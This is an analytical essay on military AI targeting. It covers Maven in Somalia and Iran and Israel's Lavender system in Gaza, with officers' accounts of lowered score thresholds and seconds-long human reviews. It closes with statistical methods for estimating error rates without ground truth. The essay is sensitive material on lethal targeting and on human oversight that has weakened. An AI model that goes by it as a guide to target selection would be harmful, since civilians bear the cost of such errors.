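Correctly detecting an object also does not establish that it is a lawful target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men in the vehicle and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

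If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success. The mistake was about who was inside. A higher confidence threshold could have prevented the attack only by accident, if the software's confidence score for the vehicle had fallen below it.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept compared the harm to civilians in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny reports the main results, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from those results.

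| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths came from the increase in civilians killed per strike.

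The increase in risk per strike could also be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still arise in roughly one comparison in four. The increase in the number of strikes is well beyond what chance would explain.

The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) finds no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It also acknowledges other causes for the rise in deaths. According to Bot Mutiny, it considers AI's role almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its reported statement included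 no figures.

The main alternative explanation is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules relaxed this requirement and allowed officers further down the chain of command to approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also describes a lower standard of certainty about civilian casualties and a shift of approval away from the White House.

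Looser rules would probably produce both more strikes and more harm per strike, so the figures could look like this even if Maven had made no difference. They are also consistent with Maven having made matters worse, or having prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. The rules changed before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the new rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

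Later strike counts suggest that, although software may make targets easier to find, presidential policy has a large effect on how many are attacked. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. Trump ordered at least 190 more in less than a year and a half of his second term. The number fell under Biden even though the military kept using Maven elsewhere and developing it.

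The underlying counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries carry out attacks in Somalia and that Airwars may attribute some of their strikes to the United States. The US has also portrayed its own covert strikes as the work of others, so counts of US strikes could be too high or too low. Official casualty figures do not resolve this uncertainty. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023), apparently describing the same strike, reports that the task force mistook a woman and child for an adult man.

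Maven's poor early accuracy doesn't explain the Somali figures either. The Intercept does not apply the rate of below 30 percent to Somalia, and the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country, so the training data covered the terrain. The Pentagon may still have tolerated more mistakes there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and she writes that the operational risks of an error were lower. Testing new software where mistakes matter least to the organisation testing it is a choice about error tolerance, even if the organisation never states a rate.

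### What officials confirm about Iran

The US war with Iran in 2026 involved far more AI than the Somali campaign. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) notes that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist air strikes there but gave few details about its role in choosing particular targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports from unnamed sources that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

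Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a video how Maven identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who ran Central Command, said that the command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets a day and that his successor was using it against Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

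Hegseth's statement concerns the final decision, not who sets the criteria for nominating targets. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate. Officials have confirmed that software nominates targets and people approve them, but they have not disclosed a confidence threshold or an error rate.

The number of nominated targets affects how well human approval can work as a check. Manson told GZERO Media that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. At ten minutes of review per target, 1,000 targets would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take about 104. She told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the potential for error could be controlled well, but she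 thought this claim needed continual testing.

### What went wrong at Minab

No public finding shows that a classifier score or a threshold caused the strike on the primary school in Minab. Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part in the error. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, an initial military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion.

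According to the same commentary, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, it probably supported this strike too, but that would not show that any of its functions introduced the mistake.

An outdated record is the best explanation for the public evidence. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record made before the wall appeared would have correctly placed the building inside a military compound, but by 2026 it would have been at least about ten years old. This is consistent with the sources who blamed outdated intelligence for the coordinates, although no published inquiry has confirmed when the record was last updated.

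If that explanation is correct, a stricter confidence threshold might not have helped. Software can match a building in a photograph to its record with high confidence even when the record is wrong about what the building is used for. A limit on the age of information, like the one in the US Army's target selection standards, would have been more useful. The military could refuse to strike a fixed target unless someone had recently confirmed its use.

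An old record does not excuse the people who reviewed the target. Recent satellite images could have revealed the wall, and local information might have identified the school. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, and TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* quotes a further question about at what point human review took place. Without answers, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer missed the warning signs, never looked for them or had too little time.

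Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system used. He added that AI, like a person, is only as good as its data. Another article in Lawfare argues that the problem was the Defense Department's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. That argument is persuasive if nobody had to check how old the record was, because a person and a program would have repeated the same error.

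Cullen raises a different possibility, that the targeting worked as intended and the United States accepted a high risk to civilians to hit an important military target, though she notes the reports of outdated databases. Her suggestion would better explain damage from a strike on the nearby base. If the missile was aimed at the school building because a record listed it as military, the planners may not have known of any risk to children.

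### Strikes with no record of the software's role

Even the US military may be unable to determine what its software contributed to a strike. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated an American air strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When the journalists asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

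Without such records, researchers cannot compare strikes in Somalia with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement. They would also need to know which version of the software was running and what threshold applied. If strikes doubled and civilian deaths tripled after an army introduced a new system, researchers could not tell from the totals whether a lower threshold had added weak nominations or commanders had begun to approve targets they used to reject.

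A test result needs similar detail before anyone can apply it to a war. Maven's success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, so a commander in the Philippines who knew only the first figure would have expected more than twice the actual rate. If the military had recorded the software's version, threshold and output for each strike, investigators could at least have checked whether the software had flagged the place where al-Rawi died.

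## Testimony: the thresholds reported from Gaza

The American documents leave open who lowers a targeting threshold in wartime, and why. Six Israeli intelligence officers have described this anonymously, though their army denies much of what they say. They told the reporter Yuval Abraham how the army had used the Lavender system to find people to attack in Gaza after the Hamas-led assault on Israel of 7 October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published his investigation, *‘Lavender’*, with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call in April 2024.

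### The score and the pressure to lower it

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The officers did not say what score made someone a target.

The February 2023 lecture mentioned earlier, about a tool that searches for people who resemble known militants, is good evidence for the claim that there was a threshold. The speaker, who headed the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told his audience at Tel Aviv University that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". +972 Magazine added in brackets that he meant the threshold for attacking a target. His own words could also refer to the score at which a name went to an analyst, and he said that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes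 the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The lecture does not show what the threshold was in October 2023 or what happened to people who scored above it.

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some people labelled as militants and many whose status is unknown, but nobody confirmed as a civilian. To turn the scores into probabilities, the developers must therefore know or assume what share of the population are militants.

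A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant pressure, including shouting, to supply more targets. Lowering the threshold to meet such demands amounts to a quota in practice. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported for The New York Times that the air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days, according to 11 officers and officials. Five officers also said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. Several witnesses therefore described pressure for targets, but the claim about the lower threshold depends on B.

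B. did not say who approved the change. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six interviews, reports that Unit 8200 refined Lavender's algorithm and adjusted its search parameters in the first few weeks of the war. That unit or the officers who planned the strikes could have lowered the threshold.

Another officer described making a similar decision on his own. The army used software called Where's Daddy? to track people on its lists and alert officers when they came home. Because the number of attacks had fallen, the officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system, which exposed more people to attack without changing anyone's score. Looking back, he thought it a serious decision and said that nobody made such decisions at a high level.

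### Who counted as an operative

The officers said that in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. Officers built a case against each one. After 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and so did not know who they were. The army turned to software because it had widened the category from dozens of people to tens of thousands.

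Kingsley describes an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters. The definition of a target also covered lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. This is one of the best-corroborated parts of the account, because the Times checked the military orders with officers who knew their contents, and the Israeli military acknowledged in its reply that it had changed its rules of engagement, though it said it had kept to the law.

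The officers also said that the definition of an operative widened and narrowed during the war. B. said the number of names "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined an operative more broadly, he said, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers, whom he considered a waste of bombs. His "bar" could mean either the score a person needed or the kinds of people who counted as operatives. The difference matters because raising the required score may not remove people who fit too broad a definition, as the earlier example of police officers showed.

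A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He warned that the software would then pick out other people with civilian communication patterns.

Even without that problem, the category was not clearly defined. One officer asked whether it included a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or one who had left the group. Another said that Lavender had marked some minors, because operatives were usually over 17 but did not have to be.

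### The check of several hundred names

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to +972 Magazine, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200, which had developed Lavender, also carried out the check.

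The sample came from people already on the list, so the other 10 percent is a false discovery rate. Even if the sample was large enough to support that figure, its meaning depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the errors as people who did not belong to the military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as correct under the first description but as an error under the second.

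The officers did not mention a minimum accuracy that Lavender had to reach. Their accounts therefore leave unclear whether the army had set an error tolerance beforehand, and would have rejected the system at, say, 85 percent accuracy, or accepted whatever result it got. They also did not mention any rule requiring a new check when the threshold or the definition changed.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves weight, since grief and anger could well have made human judgement worse. But only a comparison of the two error rates could show that Lavender did better, and no such comparison has become public.

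The army may also have been unable to tell if the error rate rose. RUSI relays a claim from the +972 investigation that the army abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. Eleven officers told The New York Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

### What reviewers checked

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the only remaining identity check for junior targets was whether the person was a man, because neither group's military wing has women. Officers could check this by listening to the person's voice. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

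This check could not catch what B. called Lavender's most common mistake. A militant would give his telephone to his son, his older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check because his voice was male, and the army would bomb him at home with his family.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, gave a more varied picture. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a similar system for buildings and other sites, took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One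 source thought it reasonable to halve the work in wartime and objected only that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

At least eight officers told The New York Times that the amount of verification varied by unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is therefore plausible for some units at some times, but it does not reliably describe the whole army.

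The brief checks were also not simply the result of a staff shortage. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre, and Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 names. If 100 soldiers were on duty at any time, checking each name for three minutes would have taken less than a day, and checking each for an hour would have taken about 15 days. The soldiers also had buildings to vet, so the work would have taken longer, but an army willing to attack more slowly could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

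### The allowance for civilian deaths

Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and sometimes authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior operatives was 15 in the first week, though officers could not really count who was at home. It then fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose family was in the house, and later rose again.

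The New York Times found documents that support the higher figure. Israeli protocols have four levels of civilian risk, which permit no deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. Kingsley reports that the order of 7 October made the highest level standard. A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, and the military removed that cap two days later. Officials called the cap a precaution, but the law professor Michael Schmitt told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota.

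The six officers disagree about how long the army went on bombing junior operatives at home. One of them, E., said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If he is right, the bombing ended at about the time the army reportedly approved using Lavender's lists without individual checks. Another said that a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army was tracking everyone Lavender had marked. The Times reports that from November the military halved the civilian allowance for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. This suggests that it was still attacking them.

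### The Israeli military's account

The IDF, on a page it updated on 19 October 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. According to the IDF, Hamas hides tens of thousands of militants among civilians, so analysts have to combine a lot of information to tell whether someone is a valid target. It says that bringing this information together in one tool makes their work more accurate and reduces the risk of error.

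The IDF describes a standing procedure that binds all Israeli intelligence officers. Under it, a person is a target only if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, and a trained and authorised human analyst must always make that identification. Tools may not be the sole basis for it, "regardless of how accurate they are", so even a check that found 99 percent of names correct would not justify adopting a tool's list without an analyst's identification. The IDF also says its procedures forbid strikes on a whole category of people without assessing each strike individually.

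In its April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It does not repeat that sentence on the 2026 page, where it neither confirms nor denies that Lavender gives people a score.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, supports part of its account under his own name. According to Opinio Juris, he and Gal Dahan, another Israeli academic, describe the tools as a very preliminary stage of targeting. Mimran also says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposes. However, he told The Washington Post that the technology had transformed the pace of targeting but, in his opinion, not its quality.

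### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of the dispute over Lavender is about labels. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to The New York Times as one of several databases of suspected militants' telephone numbers and addresses, and three people told The Washington Post that it scored people. These descriptions could both be accurate if the database includes a score from a classifier for each person.

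The 2024 denial of any predictive system is much harder to reconcile with the evidence. In a public lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described machine learning software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants and found new suspects. On the ordinary meaning of "predictive system", the lecture contradicts the denial unless the IDF had stopped using the software. The IDF might answer that it had, or that ranking people by resemblance is not prediction.

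The IDF also denies that its systems "autonomously" choose targets. The six officers did not quite allege this, since they described people who checked a target's sex, considered the expected civilian deaths and authorised the bombing. Both sides say that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about what that person had to establish first.

The two accounts of the civilian allowance could also both be true, at least formally. An officer can have a fixed maximum and still assess each strike below it, as under the American cut-off. But one officer, A., said that proportionality did not exist in practice, and +972 Magazine reports that nobody weighed the value of each junior operative against the expected harm. If that is right, the officers were not making the individual assessments that the IDF says it requires.

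The accounts conflict most sharply over verification. In his Opinio Juris essay, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott suggests that the IDF describes how the tools were designed to work, while the officers describe how soldiers used them. This would explain units that broke the rules, and it fits the IDF's reply to The New York Times that treating a listing in Lavender as proof was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. But +972 Magazine's sources say that the army itself approved using the lists without individual verification after seeing the result of the sample check. Such an approval would contradict the procedure the IDF describes.

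The answer also affects who is responsible for the mistakes. If the army gave the approval, the person who accepted a 10 percent error rate exposed every wrongly listed man to attack, and the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name were following the protocol. If it did not, the units that skipped the checks and the commanders who failed to notice are mainly responsible.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

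There are fewer independent sources on Lavender than articles about it. The Guardian relied on +972 Magazine's interviews. The Jerusalem Post summarised The Washington Post, while Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) and The Forward summarised The New York Times. That leaves three sets of interviews, and because the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether some of them spoke to more than one publication. But the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so its account is unlikely just to repeat what +972's six witnesses said.

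Human Rights Watch also analyzed the lecture and a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, described a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. It confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when or where the military had used any of these systems. Its evidence gives stronger support to the claims about how the technology works than to those about what officers did with it.

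In a comment below Elliott's essay, a former US military lawyer named Cox objected that nobody can assess the credibility of unnamed sources, and that relying on them amounts to convicting an army on hearsay. He thought the same facts could describe a military that cares about the law and has used technology to reduce harm. Elliott replied that the officers had good reason to stay anonymous, and that much of what they said matched the IDF's own statements.

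Cox is right that this evidence could not convict anyone, and Elliott's point about corroboration applies to only some of the claims. The IDF agrees that the tools exist and that analysts use them to find targets, but not that officers lowered a threshold or accepted a 10 percent error rate. Still, the officers had good reason to stay anonymous, since according to the Post it is a crime for soldiers to describe military technology without government approval. Several of them also described their own conduct in unflattering terms, and some defended the system while confirming that it made mistakes. People who wanted only to discredit the army would probably not have done that.

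Elliott also argues from the speed of the campaign. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps 10 military lawyers were on duty to review them. Cox answers that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target. The pace raises doubts about legal review, but it is weak evidence of how officers checked names from Lavender. These strikes came well before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and many of the targets probably came from the older, vetted list.

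The testimony is strongest on what the officers did themselves, such as listening for a male voice or adding names to a tracking system. It is weaker on the sample check, because none of the six is quoted as having taken part in it. It also cannot show how common any practice was. For example, three officers say that a listing was enough in some units. If they are truthful, this happened, but their accounts don't establish how many strikes it led to.

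### The figure of 3,700

Commentators often say that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, which is 10 percent of 37,000. Andersin uses the same reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, but concludes only that the software may have misidentified thousands of civilians. She writes that Lavender produced "at least" 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, but +972 Magazine describes 37,000 as the peak of a constantly changing number.

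The two figures may come from different settings. The 10 percent error rate comes from a sample that staff drew about two weeks into the war. Nobody has reported when the peak occurred or what threshold and definition produced it. Suppose the sample came from a list of 25,000 names, 2,500 of them wrong. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 12,000 names, 40 percent of them wrong, the longer list would contain 7,300 wrong names, about 20 percent of the total. The error rate could also have fallen if Unit 8200 improved the algorithm after the check.

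A rough comparison with the number of fighters suggests that 3,700 is too low an estimate of the wrong names. If only 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 33,300 real militants. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If the two groups had 35,000 fighters between them, the software would have had to find 95 percent of them, although B. said that Israel did not know who the junior ones were. If it found 80 percent, 9,000 of the 37,000 names were wrong, or 24 percent.

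The estimates of Hamas's strength may be too low. The calculation also counts anyone who was not a fighter as wrong, while the army may have counted police officers and other government employees as correct.

The figure is not a count of deaths either. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and one officer said that when his colleagues called off a strike, there were "another 36,000 waiting". Reviewers would also have removed any women. But a strike on a wrongly identified man could kill his whole family, and the figure does not include those deaths. Lavender probably marked thousands of people who were not fighters, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

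### Records that could settle the dispute

RUSI's analyst thinks outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. A few specific records would be enough to resolve most of the open questions.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did officers lower the threshold when they ran short of targets? | A dated log of Lavender's settings and of who changed them |
| Did the training data include civil defence workers? | The labelled data and the written definition of an operative |
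| What did the 10 percent measure? | The worksheet of the sample check, with its date, its threshold and the test of a correct name |
| Did the army authorise the use of the lists without individual verification? | Orders from late October 2023 and any changes to the standing procedure |
| How often did analysts reject a name? | Review logs that show the time spent, the evidence used and the result |

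The IDF could reasonably refuse to publish the training data or the strike files, which might expose its informants and methods. It would reveal much less by publishing how many of Lavender's names its analysts reviewed each week and how many they rejected. Rejection of a substantial share of the names of junior operatives would be strong evidence for the IDF's account, but if analysts rejected almost no names except those of women, the officers' account would be hard to dispute.

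## Statistical methods: whether a wartime error rate can be known without ground truth

Even if the IDF published the worksheet from its sample check of Lavender, outsiders would not know how many names on the list were wrong. The checkers had no ground truth, so they compared the software's answers with their own judgements, which could also be mistaken. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a test for a disease that no test detects perfectly. All their methods for correcting the result need information from outside the check, such as a group of people whose status is certain or a second source with different errors.

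### What a sample of 300 names can show

Suppose the sample of several hundred names contained exactly 300, drawn at random, and the checkers confirmed 270. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share confirmed runs from about 86 to 93 percent. If the checkers had gone through a full list of 10,000 names, they would probably have rejected between 700 and 1,400. Checking 1,200 names instead of 300 would narrow the interval to about 88 to 92 percent.

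This interval accounts only for sampling error. It estimates how the checkers would have classified the rest of the list, which may differ from who those people were. If checkers accept half of the civilians they see as targets, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong error rate.

The sample may also have included known militants whom developers had used to train Lavender, since these people presumably scored highly and appeared on its list. Including them would lower the measured error rate. If 3,000 of 10,000 listed names were known militants and 1,000 of the other 7,000 were wrong, the error rate would be 10 percent for the whole list but 14 percent for the people the software had newly identified. +972 Magazine does not report whether the checkers excluded the people used in training.

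*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) examines what an evaluator can learn when the developer may have trained the software on the test cases. An evaluator who sees only the software's answers to those cases can estimate its accuracy only if a small number of cases make up nearly all of its work. A transit company's chatbot might meet this condition because passengers keep asking the price of a monthly pass. Targeting software applied to a population of two million does not, so an army needs to test it on people whose data the developers have not used.

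### Correcting for checkers who make mistakes

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests. It uses the checkers' sensitivity, which is the share of real members they confirm, and their specificity, which is the share of wrong flags they reject. For a sample of flagged names, specificity is the same as the detection rate. The checkers confirm most of the real members and some of the others, so

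confirmed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

which rearranges to

true share = (confirmed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the checkers recognise 98 percent of real members but reject only half of the wrong flags. If they confirm 90 percent of the sample, the true share of members is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 83 percent, and the error rate is about 17 percent instead of 10. A sample of 300 would then contain 250 members and 50 other people. The checkers would confirm 245 of the members and 25 of the others, a total of 270, or 90 percent of the sample.

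The next table keeps the 90 percent result and the 98 percent sensitivity, and varies how many wrong flags the checkers reject.

| Share of wrong flags rejected | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 8 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent |
| 70 percent | 12 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent |
| 30 percent | 29 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent |

Checkers who rejected only 10 percent of wrong flags would confirm 90 percent of a list that contained no members. If they confirmed less than 90 percent, the formula would give a negative number of members. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out this defect in the formula's medical use.

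The correction also makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles the width of the interval, so the error rate could be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent, even if the army knew the checkers' accuracy exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when checkers are poor at telling the two groups apart.

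An army would have to measure the checkers' accuracy too. If it gave them the files of 40 people who were certainly civilians and they rejected 20, their true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in an estimate. It used a classifier to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The researchers recalculated the estimate 10,000 times, varying the sample of papers and the classifier's assumed accuracy. They acknowledge that the correction still assumes the classifier was equally accurate for all pairs.

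The correction therefore requires some ground truth, though for fewer people. An army might know that some prisoners were fighters and that some aid workers were civilians. But an aid worker with an identity card is easier to clear than a man who uses his militant brother's old phone. If the army measured specificity on aid workers, it would probably overestimate how often its checkers catch the software's real mistakes.

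Checkers who never object provide even less information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found no defects in a batch of automated conversations in which people later confirmed 23. When a reviewer reports no defects, the formula cannot recover the true number, and the study concludes that nobody can put a limit on it without independent human data. By the same reasoning, a 100 percent approval rate could mean the target list is perfect or nobody is really checking it.

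### Checkers who share the software's mistakes

If software flags a civilian because he uses his militant brother's old phone, an analyst who reads the same call records may make the same mistake. The analyst might correctly clear 99 of 100 civilians chosen at random but a smaller share of those on the list, whose records resemble a militant's. An analyst who sees the software's score before judging the case has another reason to agree with it.

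Agreement between the software and a checker can mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake. *JABER* (2026), a method for controlling the quality of labels made by people and AI, continues to allow for both possibilities as it collects more judgements.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

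effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a test of ten AI judges, which were language models that chose the better of two answers, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three more advanced models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their ρ was 0.56, and they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

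These figures come from language models and may not apply to intelligence officers. But ten analysts may also make the same mistakes if they read the same intercepts and use the same definition of an operative. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by combining strong and weak models than by using the strong ones alone, although on one set of questions the majority vote of the three strong models was still the most accurate. An army might learn more from one source of a different kind, such as a captured membership roll, than from five extra analysts.

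If the army cannot measure how far the mistakes overlap, it can give a range for the error rate. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) works out every level of accuracy that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. If an army knew only that its checkers rejected between 30 and 90 percent of wrong flags, the 90 percent result would mean an error rate between 9 and 29 percent.

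### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect sources

Latent-class models are designed to estimate error rates without ground truth. They treat each person's true status as unknown and use the pattern of agreement between several sources to estimate how accurate each source is. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used version in 1979. Their algorithm starts with an estimate of each person's status, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate how often each source errs. It then re-estimates each person's status, giving more weight to the sources that appear more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

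Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates without ground truth using only two tests, if researchers use both in two populations. Each population gives three independent figures, because every case falls into one of four combinations of results and the four shares add up to 100 percent. Two populations give six figures, enough to solve for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of infected individuals in each population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions this requires. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other. Each test must have the same accuracy in both populations. Among animals with the same true status, an error by one test must not make an error by the other more likely.

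An army could try this with a phone-based classifier and reports from informants in two districts. The share of fighters probably differs between districts, but the other assumptions are doubtful. It may have good informants in one district and hardly any in the other. If officers asked informants about people the classifier had already flagged, the informants' errors would also depend on the classifier's errors.

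If two sources share every mistake, they never disagree, and the model's estimated error rate for both is zero. Suppose both mark the same 900 of 1,000 people as fighters, although only 750 are. The model estimates that there are 900 fighters and no errors by either source.

Errors that are only partly shared also cause serious problems. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 sets of conditions with 1,000 data sets for each. A model that assumed independent errors typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40. In targeting, this would mean underestimating how many fighters both sources miss.

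Standard checks on the model did not reliably reveal the problem. They identified the correct pair of tests only 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly identified the two unrelated tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. An analyst who trusted these checks would often correct for the wrong dependence.

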